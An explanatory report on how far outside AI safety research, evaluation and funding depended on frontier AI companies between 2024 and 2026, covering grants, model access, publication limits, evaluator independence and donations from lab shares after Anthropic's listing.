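# Whether AI safety became more or less dependent on frontier AI companies, 2024–2026

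## What dependence on a lab means, and where the field stood in early 2024

AI safety is the study of how to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including harm from people who misuse a model and from models that act against their operators' wishes. Some of this work happens inside the companies that build the most capable models. The rest happens in universities, charities and government bodies, where researchers often need something from those companies, such as a grant or early access to a model, before they can start. Their dependence on the companies may well have changed differently for each of these needs between January 2024 and December 2026.

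Frontier AI companies, also called frontier labs, train the most capable general-purpose models. The usual examples are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Outside researchers study how these models fail and how to make them safer. Third-party evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test a lab's models or review its claims about their safety. Funders pay for much of this outside work. The largest, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Government institutes also test frontier models. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, and the United States has what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

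The AI safety field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that it had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, so the number in early 2024 was somewhere in between. Of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count, 85 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. These headcounts are guesses based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and some readers thought the lab figures were too low. One reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, compared with 30 in the paper's table.

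### Five channels

A lab can give or withhold support for outside safety work through five channels: money, model access and computing power, permission to test and publish, staff, and the choice of research topics.

Money includes grants and contracts from a lab, and donations from people whose wealth is in lab shares. It is the easiest of the five to replace, because a dollar from any other source buys the same things.

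Model access is harder to replace, partly because it comes in grades. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights (the numbers set by training), follow its internal activity and fine-tune it (train it further). Grey-box access lies between the two. The paper also coins the term "outside-the-box access" for access to material around a model, such as its training data, its code and the results of the lab's internal tests. Auditors with only black-box access cannot fine-tune a model, so they may miss harmful abilities that fine-tuning can bring out but ordinary questioning does not. Computing power belongs in the same channel as model access, since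 labs often supply it as free credits for running their own models.

Access to a model does not always include permission to test it or publish the results. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of leading AI companies prohibit independent evaluation of most sensitive flaws. Companies write these terms to deter abuse, but the terms also cover researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith. Companies have suspended some researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Non-disclosure agreements restrict evaluators with early access by letting the lab decide what the public may learn.

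Staff move between labs and the organizations that evaluate them. Companies lend employees to government institutes, and former employees start evaluation organizations, sometimes while they still hold shares in their old company or are bound by an exit agreement that restricts what they can say about it.

The choice of research topics is the hardest of the five to measure. A lab can steer it openly, by listing preferred subjects in a call for grant applications, or without meaning to. Longpre and colleagues warn that researchers who cannot predict a company's reaction may study milder attacks than the ones that matter, or stay with text and avoid more disturbing images. Their evidence is informal, drawn from conversations among themselves and with other colleagues, though many of the participants had run into the obstacles themselves.

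### Four questions to ask of any channel

Some ties to a lab are harmless, while others create serious dependence. To tell which, it helps to ask who controls the resource, whether they can withdraw it at will, whether there is a substitute, and whether they could withdraw it in retaliation for a finding.

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer controls the model until release but cannot recall the copies, so a researcher who publishes a result that embarrasses the developer still has the model. An unreleased model is available only from the lab, which can close a researcher's account at any time and, if it dislikes a report, could deny its writers access next time. Most ties between researchers and labs fall somewhere between these cases. A grantee, for example, can generally keep a grant that has already arrived but has no claim on a renewal.

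The question about punishment concerns what a lab could do, because a researcher who thinks a lab could punish them may leave out a paragraph even if the lab never punishes anybody. A philanthropist can score as badly on these questions as any company, but a foundation does not usually make the product its grantee is testing. A foundation whose wealth is in lab shares comes closer to that position.

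Dependence can fall in one channel while it rises in another. A hypothetical evaluator has a budget of $2 million, half of it from a lab, and tests models only after release, through the same paid service as any customer. Two years later, foundations have raised its budget to $20 million, of which the lab contributes $2 million, and the evaluator spends its time testing unreleased models through an account that the lab opened and can close. It now depends less on the lab for income, since losing the lab's money would cut its budget by a tenth instead of half, but it depends more on the lab for access, since the lab could end most of its work by closing the account, even if it kept paying.

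In this example the lab's share of the budget fell from 50 to 10 per cent while the amount doubled. The lab's withdrawal would therefore hurt less, even though more work now depends on its money. Across a whole field, a low average share can hide a group funded entirely by one lab's grants. Money from nine other sponsors also cannot replace lost access to a lab's model.

### Who paid for safety work

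At the start of 2024, safety work outside the labs depended far more on one philanthropic source than on any lab's grants. It had seemed about to gain a second such source in February 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX opened its Future Fund. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt in November. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* estimates that expected funding for all causes concerned with the long-term future fell by potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

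However, FTX was not a neutral alternative to the labs. According to *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and other FTX employees had led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, citing the New York Times, reports that the exchange had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. Given the Anthropic round, that total probably includes investment as well as charity.

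With FTX gone, these were the main sums for 2023 in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*:

| Source | AI safety spending, 2023 | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | Mainly Good Ventures |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| US National Science Foundation | $10 million | US government, with help from Open Philanthropy |
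| Long-Term Future Fund | $4.3 million | Individual donors, Open Philanthropy and others |
| Safety teams inside AI companies | About $32 million (range $19–54 million) | The companies themselves |

The company figure is much less certain than the rest. It multiplies guessed team sizes at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller firm, Conjecture, by guessed salaries, then doubles the result to cover overheads. It probably understates what the labs spent on computing. It also measures what the companies spent on their own staff, none of which went to anyone outside them.

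In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Todd (2024) put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety funding above half. Individual organisations often got about 80 per cent of their income from this one donor. Coefficient Giving has described itself as holding a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and invited other donors to correct its blind spots.

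By the time Todd wrote, in December 2024, Good Ventures had already stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and the rationality community around the forum LessWrong. Todd, who had just helped to recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, guessed that groups in the categories Good Ventures would not fund, or not fund fully, could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic capital. In that fund's latest round, they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. These are one insider's estimates, but they suggest that groups had few alternatives when this funder, a foundation rather than an AI company, withdrew.

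The labs' own grant schemes were small by comparison. On 25 October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund (OpenAI, *Frontier Model Forum updates*, 2023). Part of the money came from philanthropists, including Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. An outside body, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund, so the companies were somewhat removed from the choice of grantees. Meridian began the first round of grants in April 2024. According to the *AI Safety Fund* page of the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' industry body, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

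In December 2023 OpenAI opened a second scheme, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, also of $10 million, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, and a one-year fellowship of $150,000 to graduate students, half of it for computing and research costs. According to a comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, at least half of the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, so OpenAI probably spent less than its name on the scheme suggested. OpenAI set the agenda, but loosely. It listed subjects it was "particularly interested in funding", starting with weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how a weak supervisor, such as a human, can train a much stronger model. But the list ended with a broad "many other research directions", and applicants needed no earlier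 experience in the field. Both schemes were single sums rather than yearly income, so a lab that lost interest could let the money run out.

### Who could test the models

Government funding for testing was larger and did not come from the labs. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, building on a taskforce with £100 million of public funding. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, provided the need for it continued, and gave the institute priority on publicly funded supercomputers. The institute was in a much weaker position on access to models. The same paper says the institute's research "will depend on access to frontier AI systems", which the companies had pledged to the taskforce and which the government still hoped to obtain for the institute.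 The institute was not a regulator and had no say over model releases. It also planned to bring in staff on loan from companies. The United States created its own institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology at about the same time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*.

Outside evaluators had little access to the leading models. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, voluntary audits of these models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. In May, the blogger Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the labs in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* and found only one recent case of a lab giving an evaluator a model before release. Google DeepMind had apparently shared versions of Gemini with the British institute, but with the safety training in place and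 no option to fine-tune. Testers with this kind of access can learn how well the safeguards hold, but less about what the model could do without them. Stein-Perlman also suspected that the companies had never made the specific commitments to the British institute that press reports described.

The labs had reasons for holding back. Anthropic said its earlier work with METR had required "significant science and engineering support" on its side. Early sharing also raises the risk of leaks. One reader of the post recalled a lab employee saying that outside evaluators were slow and that the lab was far better at drawing out its own models' abilities. That is hearsay, though it sounds plausible for 2024. Even if the lab was better at testing, that would not give the public a result it could check.

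Many people took METR, known as ARC Evals until December 2023, for an auditor because it had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023. METR (2023) added to the confusion by writing on its homepage that it was partnering with Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their systems. On 30 May 2024 its founder, Beth Barnes, posted *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, which explained that METR had not audited GPT-4, Claude or anything else. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to report findings to anyone outside the labs, and there was no formal expectation that the tests would affect a release. METR saw several early versions of GPT-4 but could not fine-tune any of them, and it never had the version OpenAI released, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested. The companies had also given METR computing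 credits.

Barnes was blunter two months later in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview. No law or industry standard gave METR a right to any access, she said, and it could publish research from its work with a lab only after asking that lab's permission. Until that changed, "no one should consider us to be doing this kind of thing", meaning independent oversight. (By 2026 METR was publishing summaries of its own pre-deployment evaluations.)

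The interview also showed how the staff channel applied to the head of an evaluator. Barnes had left OpenAI in 2022 and signed a release that barred her from disparaging the company or disclosing the clause. She held OpenAI shares while she was building the evaluation group, made a binding pledge to give 80 per cent to charity, and had sold all of them by the end of 2023. She said the clause had made little difference, because she understood it to allow true and reasonable criticism, and non-disclosure obligations already covered anything she knew from inside OpenAI or from METR's work with the company. METR had also chosen to avoid general verdicts on the labs; Barnes compared it to the people who measure the air in a chicken barn, rather than those who write angry letters about it. An outsider could not easily have distinguished that choice from caution towards a company that controlled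 METR's access.

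## New money from foundations and governments

A few months after that interview, METR received its first large grant, which came from philanthropists rather than a lab. They gave through the Audacious Project, a program hosted by the nonprofit TED that brings donors together each year to back a small group of charities. In 2024 it raised about $38 million for Canary, a project in which METR and the research institute RAND develop tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems. About $17 million of this was for METR. Both figures come from METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) gives no amount, but states that the project aims to make rigorous pre-release testing possible for any new AI system by 2027.

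The grant was large for METR. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile built from charity data, puts METR's expenses at $8.2 million in one year, so $17 million would cover about two years at that rate. RAND also supports related work from its own discretionary research funds, according to its *Canary*.

### Where the foundations' money comes from

A foundation that makes decisions independently of the labs may still owe its wealth to them. For the Audacious Project, this link is weak. Its funding group includes the Gates Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, whose fortunes come from Microsoft and Amazon, now major investors in OpenAI and Anthropic. But both fortunes are older than the labs, and METR does not say which members of the group paid for Canary.

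The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, which also support METR, have even weaker ties to frontier AI companies. Their endowments come from oil and computer hardware, respectively. Like most large endowments, they may hold some technology shares, but their income does not depend on any single AI company.

Schmidt Sciences is a less clear case because Eric Schmidt made his fortune at Google, which owns Google DeepMind and is an investor in Anthropic. Besides its part in the AI Safety Fund of 2023, Schmidt Sciences has given to METR and the Alignment Project, a British-led grant fund. Neither recipient has published the amount. A grantee that studies Google's models would have some reason to disclose money from Schmidt Sciences, even though Schmidt no longer runs Google.

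The Survival and Flourishing Fund has the closest tie to a lab of any funder in this group. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 essay on safety funding, reports that the fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and is an observer on the company's board. The essay puts the fund's giving at $150 million since 2019. Tallinn was rich before Anthropic existed, so only part of this can be money from lab equity. Outsiders can't tell how much, but it would be wrong to count the fund as having no stake in a lab.

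Longview Philanthropy advises donors and runs pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people. According to the same essay, it has directed $198 million towards reducing AI risk. Pooling makes the origin of the money hard to trace, because grantees see only Longview's name. Some of the contributors may well hold lab shares. Without a list of them, Longview's money can't be classed as either independent of the labs or tied to them, so it belongs in a separate category.

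### METR's donors

METR is an example of how an evaluator can spread its income across many funders. It publicly lists 17 sources, counting staff of the trading firm Jane Street as one. They include the Audacious Project, seven foundations, the British AI Security Institute, the pooled funds of Longview and the German charity Effektiv Spenden, grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended, and individuals such as Dylan Field, a founder of the design company Figma. Coefficient Giving is not on the list, though *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that it gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022.

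METR does not take money from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations from frontier lab employees or donations made at their direction. This is stricter than its earlier rule. Barnes had written in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding.

The stricter rule still allows some money connected to a lab. METR's ban doesn't cover Tallinn or Jane Street, which has itself bought Anthropic shares, because neither is a lab employee. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, an aggregator's entry that still needs checking, records a 2025 grant of up to $548,000 from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most of it conditional on matching gifts. The grant would be about 7 per cent of METR's annual expenses, based on Impala's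 figure, and METR could probably survive losing it.

METR's list of 17 donors gives no amounts, so it doesn't show whether the gifts were similar in size or one donor gave most of the money. The Audacious grant was probably much larger than the others. METR describes the grant as its first "institutional-scale" funding, and will have to replace it or shrink when it runs out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes a dated, itemised list of its funding. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving gave it at least $34 million between March 2025 and October 2026, including a single grant of $22.7 million. Epoch AI discloses more about its income than METR but seems to rely far more on one donor.

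Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, shows how sharply revenue can swing when an organisation has few donors. Its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and lived off its reserves, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. American charities often book a multi-year grant in the year it is promised, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that a donor left. But an organisation with many supporters would rarely report a year with almost no revenue.

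METR also uses "significant free tokens" from the companies whose models it tests. The tokens are worth money, though METR does not count them as funding.

### Public money

The British institute's budget is now about as large as the roughly $90 million that the field's four main outside funders provided in 2023. The British science ministry budgeted £66 million for the institute in the financial year 2025/26 (DSIT, 2025), or about $88 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for a grant in early 2026.

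DSIT then planned £60 million a year until 2029/30, a cut of 9 per cent in cash terms and more after inflation, although it describes the money as enough to maintain the institute's current operations. It also warns that its figures are only a guide, because it may move money away from programmes that underspend or underperform. The government can therefore withdraw support too, although a lab cannot order it to do so.

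A year later the government reversed the cut. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October 2026, ministers announced an additional £120 million for the institute but did not say over what period. The sum is half of what DSIT had planned for the four years from 2026/27. If the institute spends it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported that the wider AI package was worth more than £700 million, but much of that was for British technology firms, so the full amount is not safety funding.

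Most of the institute's budget pays for its own work, not for outside researchers. Its grant schemes are much smaller:

- The Systemic Safety Grants, for research on risks from AI in areas such as healthcare and energy, had £8.5 million set aside and £4 million in the first phase, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The institute selected 20 projects.
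- The Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered £5 million in total, as Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported. UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* sets the range at £50,000 to £200,000 per project.

Neither scheme lists a lab among its partners. The institute ran the first with two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK.

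Britain also funds AI safety research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk science. Its Safeguarded AI programme supports work on mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely. ARIA's total budget was £184 million in 2025/26, and DSIT plans to raise it to £400 million by 2029/30, but that budget covers many fields and DSIT does not give a separate figure for Safeguarded AI. The estimate below excludes ARIA's budget because counting all of it as safety money would inflate the public total several times over.

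The European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models, pays METR for technical assistance in assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system. METR calls the contract a small part of its income. The arrangement matters more than the sum, because a regulator wants to hear bad news about a model, or at least has no commercial reason to avoid it.

American public funding looks much smaller. The National Science Foundation's safety programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, was worth $10.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. A researcher who lost Open Philanthropy's support could not treat the programme as a fully separate source of funding.

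### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project uses public, philanthropic and company money to fund alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The UK government announced the fund on 30 July 2025 in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, with over £15 million, grants of up to £1 million each, and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Anthropic was a founding partner. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined and the total had reached £27 million.

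Only a few of the backers' contributions are public:

| Backer | Known contribution | Form |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Cash grant |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million | Cloud computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research organisation CIFAR | Up to $1 million, for research in Canada | Grants |
| Anthropic | No amount published | Computing resources, according to Transformer |
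| Microsoft | No amount published | Not specified |
| British public bodies, Schmidt Sciences and other funders | No separate amounts published | Mixed |

The Canadian figure comes from CIFAR. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic supplied computing, but the government's launch notice mentions only AWS as a supplier.

OpenAI's grant is about 21 per cent of the £27 million. It is also nearly half of the £12 million that the fund gained between its launch and February 2026, so the growth depended on a lab much more than the original fund did. Adding the AWS credits brings the known company share to between 33 and 39 per cent, depending on whether the £27 million already includes them. The true share must be higher, because Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed, and it could plausibly be half. AWS's parent company is a large investor in Anthropic,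 though AWS does not train one of the leading models itself.

The UK AI Security Institute mostly decides which proposals receive funding. In the first round, its researchers screened short proposals and then helped shortlisted applicants improve them. A separate panel that excluded those researchers assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025).

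However, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder in the coalition to review and score applications "according to their own criteria". This rule makes sense for a Canadian funder that wants to support Canadian research, or a venture capital firm that wants to buy shares in a start-up, but it would also allow a lab to favour projects it likes. The guidance does not list which funders meant to use the rule.

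In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI writes that its money does not influence the selection process and only raises the number of vetted projects that the fund can afford. The dates support this. The institute had planned to tell applicants the results in November 2025, and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. A second organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, also helps to administer the grant. On this evidence OpenAI had little chance to steer the first round, and that is a stronger safeguard than the company's assurance. A second round would lack this safeguard, because applicants would know from the start that OpenAI was paying.

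AI companies could also influence the fund through its seven expert advisers, who guide its research direction, though the application rules give them no part in choosing grants. Zico Kolter, one of the seven, is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer pointed out. OpenAI later became one of the largest known donors, but the government's list of advisers gives only Kolter's post at Carnegie Mellon University. Another adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The other five include independent critics of the labs, such as Yoshua Bengio.

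The institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and who funded it, with standard reporting rules for government grants and possibly tighter ones for projects with venture capital. It advised researchers to check before publishing. This is a weaker guarantee of freedom to publish than most academics would expect from a public research council.

The fund drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or fewer than one in 13, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute later said it had given out the whole £27 million, which would make the average award around £450,000.

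The winners included economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in check, and physicists at Stanford who want to make training more predictable. Much of this work needs little or no access to AI labs' unreleased models. Outside funding gives researchers the most independence in this kind of work because they don't need anything else from the labs.

The fund may make only one round of grants. In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the UK AI Security Institute expected it to open that summer. The institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants. Researchers who hired staff on a first-round grant therefore have no obvious place to apply for its renewal.

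### Credits for a biosecurity lab

In October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, a second scheme funded by both government and companies, with a much larger share from the companies. The lab will be an independent nonprofit that uses AI to detect biological threats early and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will start with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £100 million each from OpenAI and Anthropic.

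Two thirds of the headline figure therefore comes from labs, as credits, access to models and, from Anthropic, technical support. Credits are worth less to the recipient than cash, because they only buy the donor's product, and they cost the donor less than their list price. The public £100 million can pay for scientists and equipment whatever the companies do. But if the scientists build their methods around two companies' models, they will find it hard to switch to others when the credits run out.

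HM Treasury presented the package that includes this lab as a way to make Britain less dependent on other countries. That may be right for chips and cyber defence, but the Biosecurity Lab, a new institution funded by the government, will rely on two American companies from its first day.

The lab does not mainly test or study frontier models, so it is at the edge of what most of the field calls AI safety. It should not count toward a total for safety research. If it did, the companies' credits would far outweigh every foundation grant described above.

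### Did the share from outside the labs rise?

No reliable total exists for external AI safety funding in 2025 or 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* comes closest, but its figures are contradictory. It estimates that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017, or 30 to 40 per cent of all tracked funding, which would imply a total of $840 million to $1.1 billion. The essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes since 2011.

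A rough estimate is still possible for grants alone. It counts money from sources with no evident stake in a lab over the three years 2024 to 2026, at $1.34 to the pound:

| Source | Amount counted | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Canary | $38 million | The whole grant falls within the period |
| Systemic Safety Grants | $5 million | First phase only |
| Challenge Fund | $7 million | The institute awarded the full amount |
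| Alignment Project | $22 million | £27 million, less OpenAI's grant and £5 million of AWS credits |
| Total | $72 million | About $24 million a year |

The total still includes unknown sums from Anthropic, Microsoft and Schmidt Sciences in the Alignment Project line, and it leaves out Pew, Packard, ARIA and every donor who has not published an amount. It could easily be several million dollars a year too high or too low.

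The comparable figure for 2023 was the National Science Foundation's $10 million, about 11 per cent of the $90 million from the four main outside funders. The yearly amount has therefore roughly doubled, even if the estimate is off by a few million.

The other funders in that 2023 total gave about $80 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The independent share of grants has risen if funders of this kind now give less than about $190 million a year, and fallen if they give more. They may well have passed that mark in 2026. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion in grants that year, and a fifth of that would exceed $190 million on its own. The independent share most likely rose in 2024 and 2025 and then fell as the largest private funder expanded, but the evidence for the fall is only a forecast.

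The answer changes if the British institute's own budget is included. That budget and a third of the Canary grant come to about $100 million a year, so the other funders would need to give about $800 million a year for the independent share to fall back to 11 per cent. This comparison somewhat overstates the increase since 2023, because the 2023 baseline leaves out what the British taskforce spent before it became the institute. Even so, the public share of spending on safety work outside the labs has almost certainly grown. Most of the additional money pays civil servants to test models, and independent researchers cannot apply for it.

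## Donations and grants that come from lab shares

Private funding for AI safety still depends on the labs if it comes from lab shares. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record for a stock market debut, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Its founders have promised most of their shares to charity, many of its staff make donations that the company matches, and one of its early investors is the largest private funder of AI safety. A group that studies Anthropic's models could therefore gain or lose income when Anthropic's share price changes.

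### From a share price to a grant

A higher share price funds AI safety research only after several steps. The owner must first be free to sell the shares or give them away, and staff often have to wait some months after a company lists. The owner then gives the shares to a charity, a foundation or a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity that lets the donor claim a tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. The recipient sells the shares, perhaps years afterwards, and someone then chooses an AI safety group to receive a grant, which it can spend on salaries.

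Anthropic matches its employees' donations. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that early hires had access to a three-to-one match, and that about half of the company's employees take part in donation matching. Suppose an early hire gives 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the $83 offer price in Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*. The match adds another 3,000 shares, so the charity holds $332,000 in stock, three quarters of it from the company. If the price halves before the charity sells, it gets $166,000.

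The matching shares are Class N shares, which have no vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity loses nothing by receiving them. Other shareholders bear the cost, because each new share slightly reduces their stake in the company. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that the company showed prospective investors a non-cash expense for its giving.

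### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, a pledge that Pollard values at $112 billion at the offer price. This implies that they own about 9 per cent of the company and have pledged about 7.5 per cent. According to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), Anthropic expects roughly a fifth of its shares to go to public benefit through the founders' pledges, the employee match and a planned company fund. The fund accounts for 5 per cent of the shares, which leaves 7 or 8 per cent for the employee match. That is worth more than $100 billion, about as much as the founders have pledged.

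Very little of this has turned into cash yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is a statement of intent, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

The founders would not lose control of the company by giving their shares away. Zinner writes that a firm owned by the co-founders holds a single special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. An evaluator who accepted a co-founder's gift would therefore be taking money from someone who still helps run the lab, no matter how few ordinary shares that person had left.

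The founders can also give to whatever they like. The US Treasury Secretary said at least one of them was about to donate to Trump Accounts, a federal savings programme for children. But AI safety is such a small field that even a tiny part of the pledge would make a noticeable difference. A thousandth of $112 billion is $112 million, more than the field's four main outside funders provided in 2023.

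### The Moskovitz and Tuna stake

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose foundation Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, were early investors in Anthropic, and Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that the couple moved their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling it. The newspaper put the stake's value in the billions of dollars. The couple's spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

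Kevin Bass, a hostile source who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), gave more exact figures in September, writing that the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He also said that Good Ventures holds the stake and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The size is plausible, because $7.7 billion would be about 0.8 per cent of Anthropic at its late May 2026 value of $965 billion, which Ruwitch (2026) reported for NPR. The same fraction would have been worth about $12 billion at the listing, ignoring any dilution. But the couple's side has confirmed neither the amount nor that Good Ventures is the holder.

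Which nonprofit holds the stake matters more than the exact sum. If it is Good Ventures, the main source of money for Coefficient Giving's grants rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. If it is a separate body that funds, say, global health, the stake has little effect on AI safety. American private foundations file public tax returns that list their investments, so Good Ventures' 2025 return could settle the question.

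The transfer removed the couple's personal profit, but the charity still benefits from a high share price. On the day of the listing, Moskovitz said in a statement to the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." The statement is decent evidence that the stake has not silenced him. It gives grantees less evidence about how the nonprofit would react to a report that lowered the share price.

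If the stake rose in value, two sets of decisions would still determine whether any of the gain reached a safety group. The couple decide which causes are eligible for funding, and Coefficient Giving's staff find and recommend the grants. According to *An update from Good Ventures*, the sub-causes the couple left in 2024 made up less than 5 per cent of their annual grantmaking, and they planned to keep increasing their grants in the remaining areas. They left those sub-causes while they were getting richer, so a larger fortune does not guarantee money for any particular group.

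### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a charity that holds 26 per cent of OpenAI and controls the company through its power to appoint the board. Its stake is usually valued at about $130 billion, but AFP dates that figure to the company's restructuring in autumn 2025. Ruwitch reported that OpenAI said it was worth $852 billion in March 2026. At that valuation, the foundation's stake would be worth about $220 billion, or somewhat less if new investors have diluted it.

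These numbers have not been tested by public trading. In June, Axios expected OpenAI to have published its registration statement by the time Anthropic priced its shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Anthropic has since listed, and its shares closed at $88.91 on their second day. OpenAI was still planning to list when Olson wrote about it in October, and there is no sign that it had done so by early December. Until OpenAI lists, the foundation can use its shares to fund grants only through private sales or loans.

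A grant from the OpenAI Foundation would tie the recipient more closely to OpenAI than a gift from an employee would, because the foundation's board has power over the company and most of the foundation's assets are OpenAI shares. In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools to oversee them, counts the foundation as an AI developer when reporting its own funding.

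### Anthropic's own fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Under *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would get 5 per cent of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. At the listing valuation, 5 per cent is worth $75 billion.

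The extra shares would make the fund grow faster than the company. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company's value rose by half to $2.25 trillion, the board could increase the fund's holding to 7 per cent, or about $158 billion, which would more than double the fund's value. The people who decide what the fund supports would therefore control much more money whenever investors valued Anthropic more highly.

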